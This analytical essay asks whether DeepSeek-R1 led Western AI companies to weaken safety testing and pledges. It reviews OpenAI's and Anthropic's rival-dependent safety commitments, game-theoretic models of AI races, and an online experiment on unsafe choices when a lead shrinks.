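OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major model. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and did not need a system card. That fits the framework OpenAI published the next day, which covers every frontier model it plans to release but covers lesser updates only if they are unexpectedly capable. GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than GPT-4o, solving 55% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified compared with GPT-4o's 33%, but o3 overtook it two days later. In May OpenAI opened a web page of safety results that included GPT-4.1's.

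Google's lapse is harder to excuse. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but didn't publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until 16 April. Critics said the card lacked detail and included little about the tests for dangerous abilities. Google had promised governments in 2023 and 2024 to report on such tests. It said the March release was experimental, but anyone could use the model by then. Calling a release experimental lets a company make a model public before reporting on its safety.

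A Google director told TechCrunch that the company was still working out how best to release models at its new pace, which TechCrunch traced to the shock of ChatGPT more than two years earlier. OpenAI's reports had also drawn complaints before R1 was released. In December 2024, critics objected that some results in o1's system card came from a different version of the model than the one customers received. A faster schedule may have contributed to the lapses of spring 2025, but no public evidence connects those lapses to DeepSeek.

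### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

The April 2025 framework also describes what OpenAI may do if a rival behaves less safely. It defines two levels of danger. A model is "High" if, for example, it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model is "Critical" if it poses a new kind of threat, such as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

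If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of danger. It must meet four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that the rival has done so.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

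OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes the same conditions. The exception therefore does not apply when a rival merely catches up or when it has good safeguards.

DeepSeek-R1 could not have triggered the exception either. OpenAI wrote in the framework that even its own best models, with no safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. R1 was roughly as good as o1, an older OpenAI model. A later open-weight model could trigger the exception, though, because users can remove its safeguards. The fourth condition would then be easy to meet, since almost any safeguard is more protective than none. The second condition would be the main constraint, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

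A dangerous model that a rival has already released can affect OpenAI's release decisions even when OpenAI does not use the exception. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient.

OpenAI named no rival in the framework, and the idea was older than R1. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote to its own policy that allowed it to lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI may have had DeepSeek in mind when it wrote its version, but it already had a precedent from another American company.

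OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. It did not mention the exception. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the exception, and the third condition requires it to make any use public.

Google appealed more explicitly to international competition. On 4 February 2025, eight days after the market fell, it dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Two of its executives wrote that democracies should win a global competition for AI leadership. They surely meant competition with China, among others, but Google also wanted defence contracts. The promise had limited how people could use Google's AI and did not cover how carefully the company tested it.

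### Anthropic's lead condition

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and tied its duty to pause to the size of its lead. In the introduction to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that its old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same. It now considers this a mistake because, if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

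The new commitments concern what Anthropic calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. What Anthropic promises then depends on its competitors:

| Competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
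| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can make that argument | to match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
| At least one is close and cannot make that argument | no promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two. It describes a close and careless follower, the situation in which people fear a race. The promise in the first row also ends when the follower gets close, even if Anthropic's safety work is unfinished.

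Uncertainty about rivals further weakens Anthropic's promise to delay. Anthropic must delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, so it need not delay if it cannot tell how far behind its rivals are. It also does not define a "significant lead", so it is unclear whether the seven or eight months by which Chinese models trailed would count.

The policy still imposes some duties on Anthropic when a careless rival is close. If Anthropic believes the industry is creating a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain the benefits of continuing. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must both approve. These steps make the decision more visible but don't require Anthropic to stop.

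Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's safety measure if it is clearly better and no more costly, though not necessarily to delay for it. In April, Anthropic (2026) kept the appendix on competitors and clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Pausing is therefore at Anthropic's discretion, whereas the old policy was valuable because it seemed to take some of that discretion away.

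The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but says the company broke promises that people had relied on. He expects this to make future agreements harder to reach, both between companies and between companies and governments. That matters most to anyone who hopes rivals will slow down together, because each must trust the others to keep their word.

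GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes an argument on the other side. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. Such a policy may leave the public with a misleading picture of the risk.

Events in November 2026 offer some support for this argument. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, and did not think that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed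 the threshold by July. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold, and most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not reached it by then.

Anthropic might have been slower to make this declaration if doing so had automatically required a pause. The declaration may also mean that the first row of the table now applies. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and did not say in the filing whether it had a significant lead.

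The change is good evidence that close competitors can weaken a company's safety promises, because Anthropic stated the connection in the policy. But the policy covers competitors of any nationality. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* named OpenAI, xAI and Google as the rivals pressuring Anthropic, and reported that the company also attributed the change to a lack of agreement about federal regulation.

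### Where companies did more

OpenAI's decision to release an open-weight model was probably the largest product decision that R1 helped bring about. The company had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Pastor reports that in the Reddit session of 31 January 2025, Altman said OpenAI might have been on "the wrong side of history" over open source and had lost some of its lead. Two months later he announced an open-weight model. One commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) did not think the announcement was mainly a reaction to DeepSeek, but he believed that OpenAI would lose influence if it ignored developers who wanted open models. Meta had been courting those developers for two years. OpenAI was already arguing internally about open models, and R1 probably led it to decide.

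OpenAI then delayed the model twice. In June Altman said the research team had found something worth waiting for. On 11 July he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests, because nobody can take back weights once they are public. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, a powerful open-weight model, the same day, so OpenAI was delaying its model just as a rival was drawing attention.

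For the extra tests, OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, to imitate what a malicious user might do. It concluded that even this version stayed below the High level, and it published two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August. It also argued that they would add little to the danger, because existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, were already nearly as capable in biology. Competition from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had also given OpenAI a reason to publish.

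Other safeguards became stronger while Chinese models were close behind. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections, which include filters to block help with biological weapons and better security for the model's weights. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In July OpenAI treated a model as having High capability in biology for the first time and added the safeguards its framework required.

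OpenAI's April framework was also stricter in some respects than coverage of its treatment of persuasion suggested. It gave self-improving AI its own category and required OpenAI to stop developing any model rated Critical until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In the first week of February 2025, Meta published its first safety framework and Google updated its own. Both had promised governments in Seoul in 2024 to have such rules ready for the Paris summit. This shows that a deadline agreed with rivals could still produce safety work in the weeks after R1.

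### DeepSeek or each other?

A company's lead is its distance from its nearest rival:

lead = min(gap to rival 1, gap to rival 2, …)

Suppose Google is two months behind OpenAI and DeepSeek is ten months behind. If DeepSeek narrows its gap to four months, OpenAI still leads its nearest rival by two months. By this measure, R1 put more pressure on OpenAI only if DeepSeek became the nearest rival or competed in some way that Google did not.

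DeepSeek's advantage over OpenAI's American rivals was too small and too brief to make much difference to OpenAI's lead. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, a month before R1. xAI followed with Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week later. Even without R1, OpenAI would have faced three American competitors with reasoning models before the end of February.

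R1 did differ from those rivals in being cheap, showing its reasoning and having public weights. The changes at OpenAI that owe most to R1 were in the same areas. OpenAI showed more of its models' reasoning, published open weights and may have offered more free access. It also charged $1.10 per million tokens of input and $4.40 per million of output for o3-mini, less than a tenth of o1's price. That was still twice R1's price, and OpenAI might have planned it before January. None of these changes required less safety testing, and publishing weights led OpenAI to do more of it.

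The available evidence does not show that DeepSeek caused the shorter tests or late reports. Both problems began before R1. The tests had shrunk by May 2024, and the people who complained about them blamed American competitors. Anthropic's lead condition came a year after R1, but American rivals were also close by then.

The formula may understate DeepSeek's influence, because managers watch more than the nearest rival. An extra competitor can make a whole company more anxious, and a manager can tell staff to hurry without naming a rival. Altman's promise to bring releases forward suggests that R1 had some effect of this kind. Measuring it would require OpenAI's launch and testing schedules from before and after 20 January 2025, which the company has not published.

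American companies also push each other to move faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being the leading company "accelerates the field", and that commercial competition can lower safety standards. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But when he explains why he would not stop developing AI altogether, he argues that authoritarian states must not build it first.

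## What do models of races predict when the follower closes in?

OpenAI has not published the schedules that would show whether R1 shortened its safety tests. Economists and political scientists study the question with models of hypothetical races. They assume what a leader and a follower want, then work out how careful the leader can be depending on how far behind the follower is. These models show which facts matter in a real race.

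### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described the simplest such race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skipping precautions. Four quantities matter:

- Capability, c, is how well a team would do with no precautions at all. It lies between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 to 1. It is the probability that a team's AI works without causing a disaster if that team wins.
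- The lead, D, is the leader's capability minus the follower's.
- Enmity, e, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse it is for a team if its rival wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s, and the highest score wins. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score as much as losing one unit of capability would, and D is the part of that reduction the leader's lead can offset.

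Suppose both teams know D, and the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only if its own safety is below s − D. Its best winning choice is just under that level, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore refrains from overtaking if

s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so

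leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and D/e

The probability of disaster is 1 minus this number. Armstrong and his co-authors state the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) builds on it. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 gives 80%. The table gives other values.

| Lead, D | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0.2 |
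|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The risk depends on the lead D and the enmity e only through their ratio, D/e, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as doubling the lead.

Enmity here depends more on what a company loses if a rival wins than on how much it dislikes that rival. Bova and his co-authors illustrate this with a pledge by every company to give part of its profits from very powerful AI to good causes. If each company pledges half, and all value those causes as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls by half.

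The derivation also shows whose enmity limits the leader. The leader cuts safety because the follower would sooner take a risk than lose. How much American companies fear a Chinese victory matters less in this step than how much risk they think Chinese companies would take to prevent an American one. Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, so the distinction disappears in their paper. If rivals differ, each one sets its own limit, and the leader must respect the lowest:

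leader's safety = the smallest of 1, D₁/e₁, D₂/e₂, …

Again, only the nearest rival matters if enmity is equal, but a more distant rival can matter more if it isn't. Suppose Google trails by 0.2 and has an enmity of 0.25, while DeepSeek trails by 0.5 and has an enmity of 1. Google would allow OpenAI a safety level of 0.8, but DeepSeek would allow only 0.5.

These leads are not measured in months, and converting them requires knowing how long complete precautions would delay the leader. Suppose the delay is a year. A seven-month gap, which is Epoch AI's average for Chinese models since 2023, would then be a lead of about 0.58, and with e = 1 the risk would be 42%. If the gap shrank to four months, the risk would be 67%. But if complete precautions took only three months, the leader could finish them within either gap, and narrowing the gap from seven months to four would not add risk. Shortening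 the time that precautions take therefore protects a leader in the same way as a longer lead. Nobody knows how long complete precautions would take, or whether any delay would make such an AI completely safe.

In the bottom row of the table, the rivals are exactly level, and disaster is certain even if they barely mind losing to each other. The model gives this hard-to-believe result because the slightest advantage in score wins the whole race, so each team always gains by being a little less careful than the other.

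### What changes when teams can see the gap

A follower can be close without the leader knowing it. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, even their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. The table gives the average risk, calculated from the paper's formulas, for two teams with random capabilities. A higher μ means that differences in capability matter more relative to what a team gains by skipping precautions.

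| What teams know | e = 1, μ = 1 | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 | e = 0.5, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to think that a small sacrifice of safety will decide the race. If teams know only their own capability, the race can be safer or more dangerous than if they know everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks when it is weak, but it then wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is close.

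These averages cover every possible gap, so they hide what visibility does in a close race. Take the case of e = 1 and μ = 2, and a strong leader with a capability of 1.8. If it knows only its own strength, it chooses a safety of 0.9, and the risk is 10% wherever the follower is. If it can see the follower, the risk depends on the gap:

| Follower's capability | Risk if the gap is hidden | Risk if the gap is visible |
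|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1.6 | 10% | 80% |

Learning the follower's position reassures the leader if the follower is far behind and alarms it if the follower is close. By this account, the danger comes when the leader finds out that the follower is close, which may be long after the follower closed in. DeepSeek had been close since at least V3 in December 2024, but Washington didn't notice until R1. AI companies test each other's models, so R1 probably surprised them less than it surprised politicians and investors, and it should have changed their behaviour less.

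### How much luck decides the race

Armstrong and his co-authors assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow for luck. Their two states have the same choice between safety and speed, but state 1's chance of winning is

exp(m·k₁) / [exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)]

Here k is each state's score and m is the race's decisiveness. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and D/e, so Armstrong's race is the extreme case in which luck has no effect.

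Luck removes the strange result for level rivals. Suppose both have safety s, and one of them gives up a small amount, x. Its chance of winning rises by mx/4, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The price is an extra risk of x in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance when mes/4 = 1/2, so each state chooses

s = 2/(me), or 1 if that is smaller

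With e = 1, the risk of disaster for evenly matched rivals is 80% if m is 10, 50% if m is 4, and zero if m is 2 or less. When capabilities are public, a close race is still the most dangerous kind, but the risk can be low.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore disagree with a simple reading of the earlier paper, that knowing more about rivals raises the risk. In a numerical case with high enmity (0.9), public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that see they are far apart compete less hard, and states that see they are close have less to gain by skimping on safety.

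They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high near the end. Their example is the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing results that rivals could read. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was spending heavily to finish first. If they are right, exaggerated claims about how quickly and surely AI will advance are dangerous, because a leader who believes those claims will think small advantages decide the race.

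It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Amodei's scaling argument suggests that progress is predictable, which points to a high m. But DeepSeek did better than most people expected from its resources, and no company has held the lead for long since 2022.

The historical evidence in the paper is thin. The paper classes the space race after Sputnik as a race between close rivals who could see each other's progress, and rates the risk as high. But the United States was the follower in reaching orbit, so the example shows how a country behaves just after a rival has beaten it to a milestone. The paper also concedes that the space race was probably less dangerous overall than many other technology races. Its example of hidden capabilities is the American build-up in response to the imaginary missile gap. Both cases fit the theory, but they were chosen as illustrations, and the paper does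 not measure m in either.

In another of their results, both states take less care if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This case seems closer to AI than a race with a single dangerous test at the end, because leaders and followers both train and release models along the way.

### Effort is not the same as risk

Long before anyone modelled AI races, economists studied patent races, mostly asking how hard firms work. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed that a follower far enough behind gives up, and the leader then works at the pace it would choose with no rival. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), they added luck and found conditions under which the leader works harder than the follower and effort rises as the gap shrinks. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026),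 Fudenberg and Koh count the discouragement of followers among the main subjects of this literature. Firms in these models watch and respond to each other's progress, and a follower must see the gap to be discouraged by it.

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and others, finds that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, both in its model and in the patents of British firms. Suppose a firm earns 10 when it is a step ahead, 4 when it is level and nothing when it is behind. A level firm gains 6 by pulling ahead, and a follower gains 4 by catching up. If more competition cuts a level firm's profit to 1, it gains 9 by pulling ahead, and a follower gains only 1 by catching up. Competition therefore makes level firms innovate more and followers innovate less. Where competition is weak, most industries have level firms, so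 more competition raises innovation overall. Where it is already fierce, most industries have a clear leader and a follower with little reason to catch up, so more competition reduces innovation.

The inverted U plots effort against the strength of competition among sellers, though people sometimes cite it as if it plotted effort against the gap. R1 both narrowed the gap and, because it was very cheap, strengthened competition. In Aghion's terms, a free model that is almost as good as OpenAI's lowers the profit from being level and gives OpenAI a stronger reason to get ahead.

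Neither result implies that OpenAI would take less care. A company that works harder can hire more safety researchers as well as more engineers, if it has the money. Extra effort reduces safety only if the two compete for something scarce, such as the weeks before a launch. The patent models also don't include a disaster that would harm all the competitors. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) point out in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that the waste in these models comes from losers who spend money on research and win nothing.

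Effort and risk can even move in opposite directions. A football team that is a goal down in the last minute gains little from steady effort, so it sends its goalkeeper forward. A follower that has given up hope of winning carefully may likewise put in less steady effort and take more risk.

### When catching up makes a race safer

Stafford and his co-authors build their model around such a follower. Two states learn about a technology, advancing from level 1 to level 3, where it is completely safe. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or it can deploy either the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is risky, or a weaker version that it understands better. In one numerical case, the powerful version causes a disaster 11% of the time and the weaker version 1%.

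A follower at level 1 has only one version to deploy, and that version is risky for it. Once it reaches level 2, it can deploy something just as powerful at the lower risk. Catching up therefore gives it a safer way to compete. Whether this makes the race safer depends on whether it would have gambled while it was behind. The authors multiply enmity by a measure of how well the less advanced technology works, and find three outcomes under certain conditions:

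| Enmity × performance of the weaker technology | What the states do | Which race is more dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | both wait until the technology is safe | neither |
| Medium | the follower waits while behind, then deploys if it catches up | level rivals |
| High | the follower gambles while behind | leader and follower |

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a level race can be safer than an unequal one exactly when enmity is high. This conflicts with Armstrong's result that a smaller lead never makes the leader safer, whatever the level of enmity. The follower's role differs between the models. Armstrong's follower always loses and affects the outcome only by forcing the leader to hurry. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the follower may win or cause the disaster itself, and the leader may deploy early to end the race before either happens.

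Stafford and his co-authors also assume that knowledge which makes a technology more powerful makes any given version of it safer. That is plausible for a country that does its own research, but much less so for a company that copies. If a follower catches up by distilling another company's model, it may gain the leader's capability without learning how the leader tested or controlled it. Its progress would then not bring the caution that their race model predicts.

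I would not put much weight on the exact boundaries between these outcomes, because the paper is a preliminary draft, allows only three levels of knowledge, and reports the least dangerous equilibrium wherever there are several. But it does show that a closer follower does not always make a race riskier. A follower can be far enough behind to be desperate but still have a chance of winning. According to *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the size of the gap also affects whether a leader and a follower can make a pact to avoid racing.

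### How far would the leader go without a rival?

In the models so far, safety means taking precautions. Fudenberg and Koh instead ask how far companies push a technology that becomes dangerous as they develop it. In their model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop for good. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Until both have stopped, there is at every moment some chance, or hazard, of a disaster that ends all profits for both. This hazard depends only on the more advanced firm.

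A firm should continue as long as the percentage gain in profits from further progress is larger than the chance that the hazard destroys them. Fudenberg and Koh assume, without deriving it, that this percentage gain is at least as large when the rival is more advanced. One of their examples shows why this is reasonable. Two firms share a market according to how advanced they are. When they are level, each has half the market, and with simple numbers, a little progress raises a firm's share at a rate of 50% per unit of technology. A firm that is two units ahead already has 88% of the market, so its share can grow at a rate of only 12%. Progress brings a larger percentage gain when the rival is close because the firm still has more customers to win.

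They derive two limits from this assumption. Development always goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point. It never goes further than where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop too. The upper limit holds because each firm can see the other stop, so a firm that stops at that point knows its rival will then have no reason to continue.

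One of their examples allows a calculation. With g(t) = 1 − exp(−t), a firm's profits are given by

log profit = A·g(own technology) − C·g(rival's) + B·g(own)·g(rival's)

A is the value of progress for its own sake, C is the harm a rival does, and B is the extra value of progress when the rival is advanced. C must be at least as large as B, but it does not affect the limits. For a constant hazard h, the two limits solve

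lower: A·exp(−t) = h

upper: exp(−t)·[A + B·(1 − exp(−t))] = h

If A = 1, B = 0.5 and h = 0.1, the lower limit is ln 10, or about 2.30. The upper limit is the t that solves 1.5u − 0.5u² = 0.1, where u = exp(−t). This gives u ≈ 0.068 and t ≈ 2.69. The probability of a disaster along the way is 1 − exp(−h·t), or about 21% at the lower limit and 24% at the upper one.

In this example, a rival adds at most three percentage points to a risk that a firm would mostly have taken alone. A stronger rivalry raises the figure, but not enormously. With B = 2, the upper limit gives a risk of 29%. Blaming competition for all of the danger requires a reason why a company with no competitors would stop early.

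The calculation compares a level rival with one that never started, so it doesn't show what happens when a gap shrinks from seven months to four. In the model, a gap opens only if one firm stops before the other. In the market-sharing example, the rate at which a leader's share grows with further progress rises as its lead shrinks, from 12% at two units ahead to 27% at one unit and 50% when the firms are level. This suggests that a closer follower gives the leader a stronger incentive to advance, but the rates describe that incentive only at a single moment, and Fudenberg and Koh do not solve a race that begins with a gap.

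Changing the hazard in the same example gives an odd pattern.

| Hazard | Lower limit | Upper limit | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 2.69 | 21–24% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 29–38% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 16–25% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As a technology becomes more dangerous, the risk of disaster first rises, then falls because the firms stop sooner. Stafford and his co-authors find something similar. In one of their cases, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Making a technology slightly safer can therefore cause a disaster, because a state may deploy a version it would otherwise have been afraid to use.

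The fear restrains firms only if stopping removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after development ends. Firms then hold back only to the extent that further progress would add to the risk, so a severe but constant risk would not stop them. A higher level of risk even makes them continue longer, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect.

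### When nobody can see a rival stop

The upper limit in *Racing to Ruin* depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider what happens when this news is delayed. A firm that stops first then loses ground while its rival carries on and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue until disaster strikes. With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually, but each would prefer the other to stop first. They overshoot the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion as the delay shrinks.

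Distrust can do more damage than delay. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be the type that never stops. If trust is low enough, the only equilibrium is to race until disaster. With somewhat more trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop will very probably do so.

In the paper's numerical example, firms learn of a stop after two units of time on average, about twice as long as disaster would take to arrive if they kept racing. Even so, racing is inevitable only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%. Above about 17%, the high-trust result applies. At 50%, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4%. Without any distrust, the average delay would have to exceed 15 units before endless racing became possible. These figures show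 that endless racing takes more than a little suspicion, but they come from one set of assumptions, in which the danger is large compared with the gains from going on, so they should not reassure anyone about real companies.

Faster news about a rival can keep both firms from stopping. A firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for proof, but if both firms wait, neither stops. In the same example, with about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop, speeding up the news at first makes it impossible for the firms to stop together, and only much faster news makes it possible again.

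### What the prediction depends on

A smaller gap reduces safety in some models but not in others. The prediction depends on assumptions about the race, and each assumption has a plausible alternative.

| Question | A close follower makes the leader less careful if | The effect is weaker, absent or reversed if |
|---|---|---|
| What does safety cost? | precautions use up much of the lead | precautions are quick or cheap |
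| What does the loser lose? | losing is almost as bad as a disaster | the loser still shares the benefits |
| How much does luck matter? | a small advantage settles the race | the outcome is uncertain |
| Which rival sets the limit? | the follower is the nearest or most hostile | another rival already sets it |
| What does the follower gain by catching up? | capability only | knowledge that lets it compete safely |
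| What would it do while behind? | wait or give up | gamble |
| What makes the technology dangerous? | skipping precautions for speed | going too far, which a company might do alone |

For R1, the most important disagreement is about what the winner gets. A company that shares Amodei's view that a small lead could become permanent sees high enmity and a decisive race, so the models predict that it will become much less careful when a follower gets close. A company that doubts the value of being first, as Horowitz does, has little to gain by cutting safety, however small the gap. The models therefore give no single prediction for R1, even though both kinds of company would have seen the same benchmark scores in January 2025. Evidence about what executives believe the winner will get would be more useful than a better measurement of the gap.

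All of these models also assume that leaders calculate which choice serves them best. A real company may hurry because its staff are frightened, or keep following a safety rule that no longer serves its interests, because breaking a promise would be embarrassing. Experiments with people can test for some of this behavior.

### Visible capability and visible restraint

Transparency appears dangerous in one model and helpful in another because companies see different things in each. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable their rivals are, which leads them to cut safety near the end of a close and decisive race. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn whether their rivals have stopped, and learning this in time lets them both stop.

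R1's public weights let outsiders examine DeepSeek's capability unusually closely, but outsiders could learn almost nothing from them about DeepSeek's restraint, such as how long it tested the model before release, what it had decided not to build, or whether it was already training a successor. OpenAI is not much easier to assess from outside, since it announced o3 in December 2024 and released it only in April 2025.

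Releases are therefore a poor way to detect a pause. If a company stopped training new models today, its rivals might still see launches for months as it released models it had already finished. After that, they would see nothing new, just as they would if the company were halfway through its largest training run.

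## How do people in experiments behave when their lead shrinks?

Experiments can show whether people take less care when a rival closes in, as some of the race models predict. The closest test so far is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which paired strangers online and had each represent a company in a race for "technological supremacy".

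In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 points more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average was about nine rounds. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Each player could see the rival's last choice, progress, earnings and risk.

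The danger was a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, with a probability of

risk of setback = maximum risk × (number of Unsafe choices / number of rounds)

The winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, compared with 27 if both always chose Unsafe with a maximum of 60%, and 7 with a maximum of 90%.

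### Both main predictions failed

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before they collected the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured by a choice between six lotteries, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of lottery did not predict how often they did so.

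The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices between the two groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. (One of the paper's captions reverses the direction of this difference.)

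The results that gave the paper its title came from exploring the data after the predictions had failed. Researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance, so these results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

### What losing a step did

The exploratory analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round onwards. It estimates the odds of an Unsafe choice, meaning the probability of choosing Unsafe divided by the probability of choosing Safe.

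The rival's last move influenced players' choices most. If a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe by 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607), enough to turn an even chance into a 65% chance. In the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was weaker (a coefficient of 0.282) and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks allow for a similar reaction to a careless rival.

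The size of the lead had a less consistent effect. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step the lead shrank (0.296 in log odds), enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) unless the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice.

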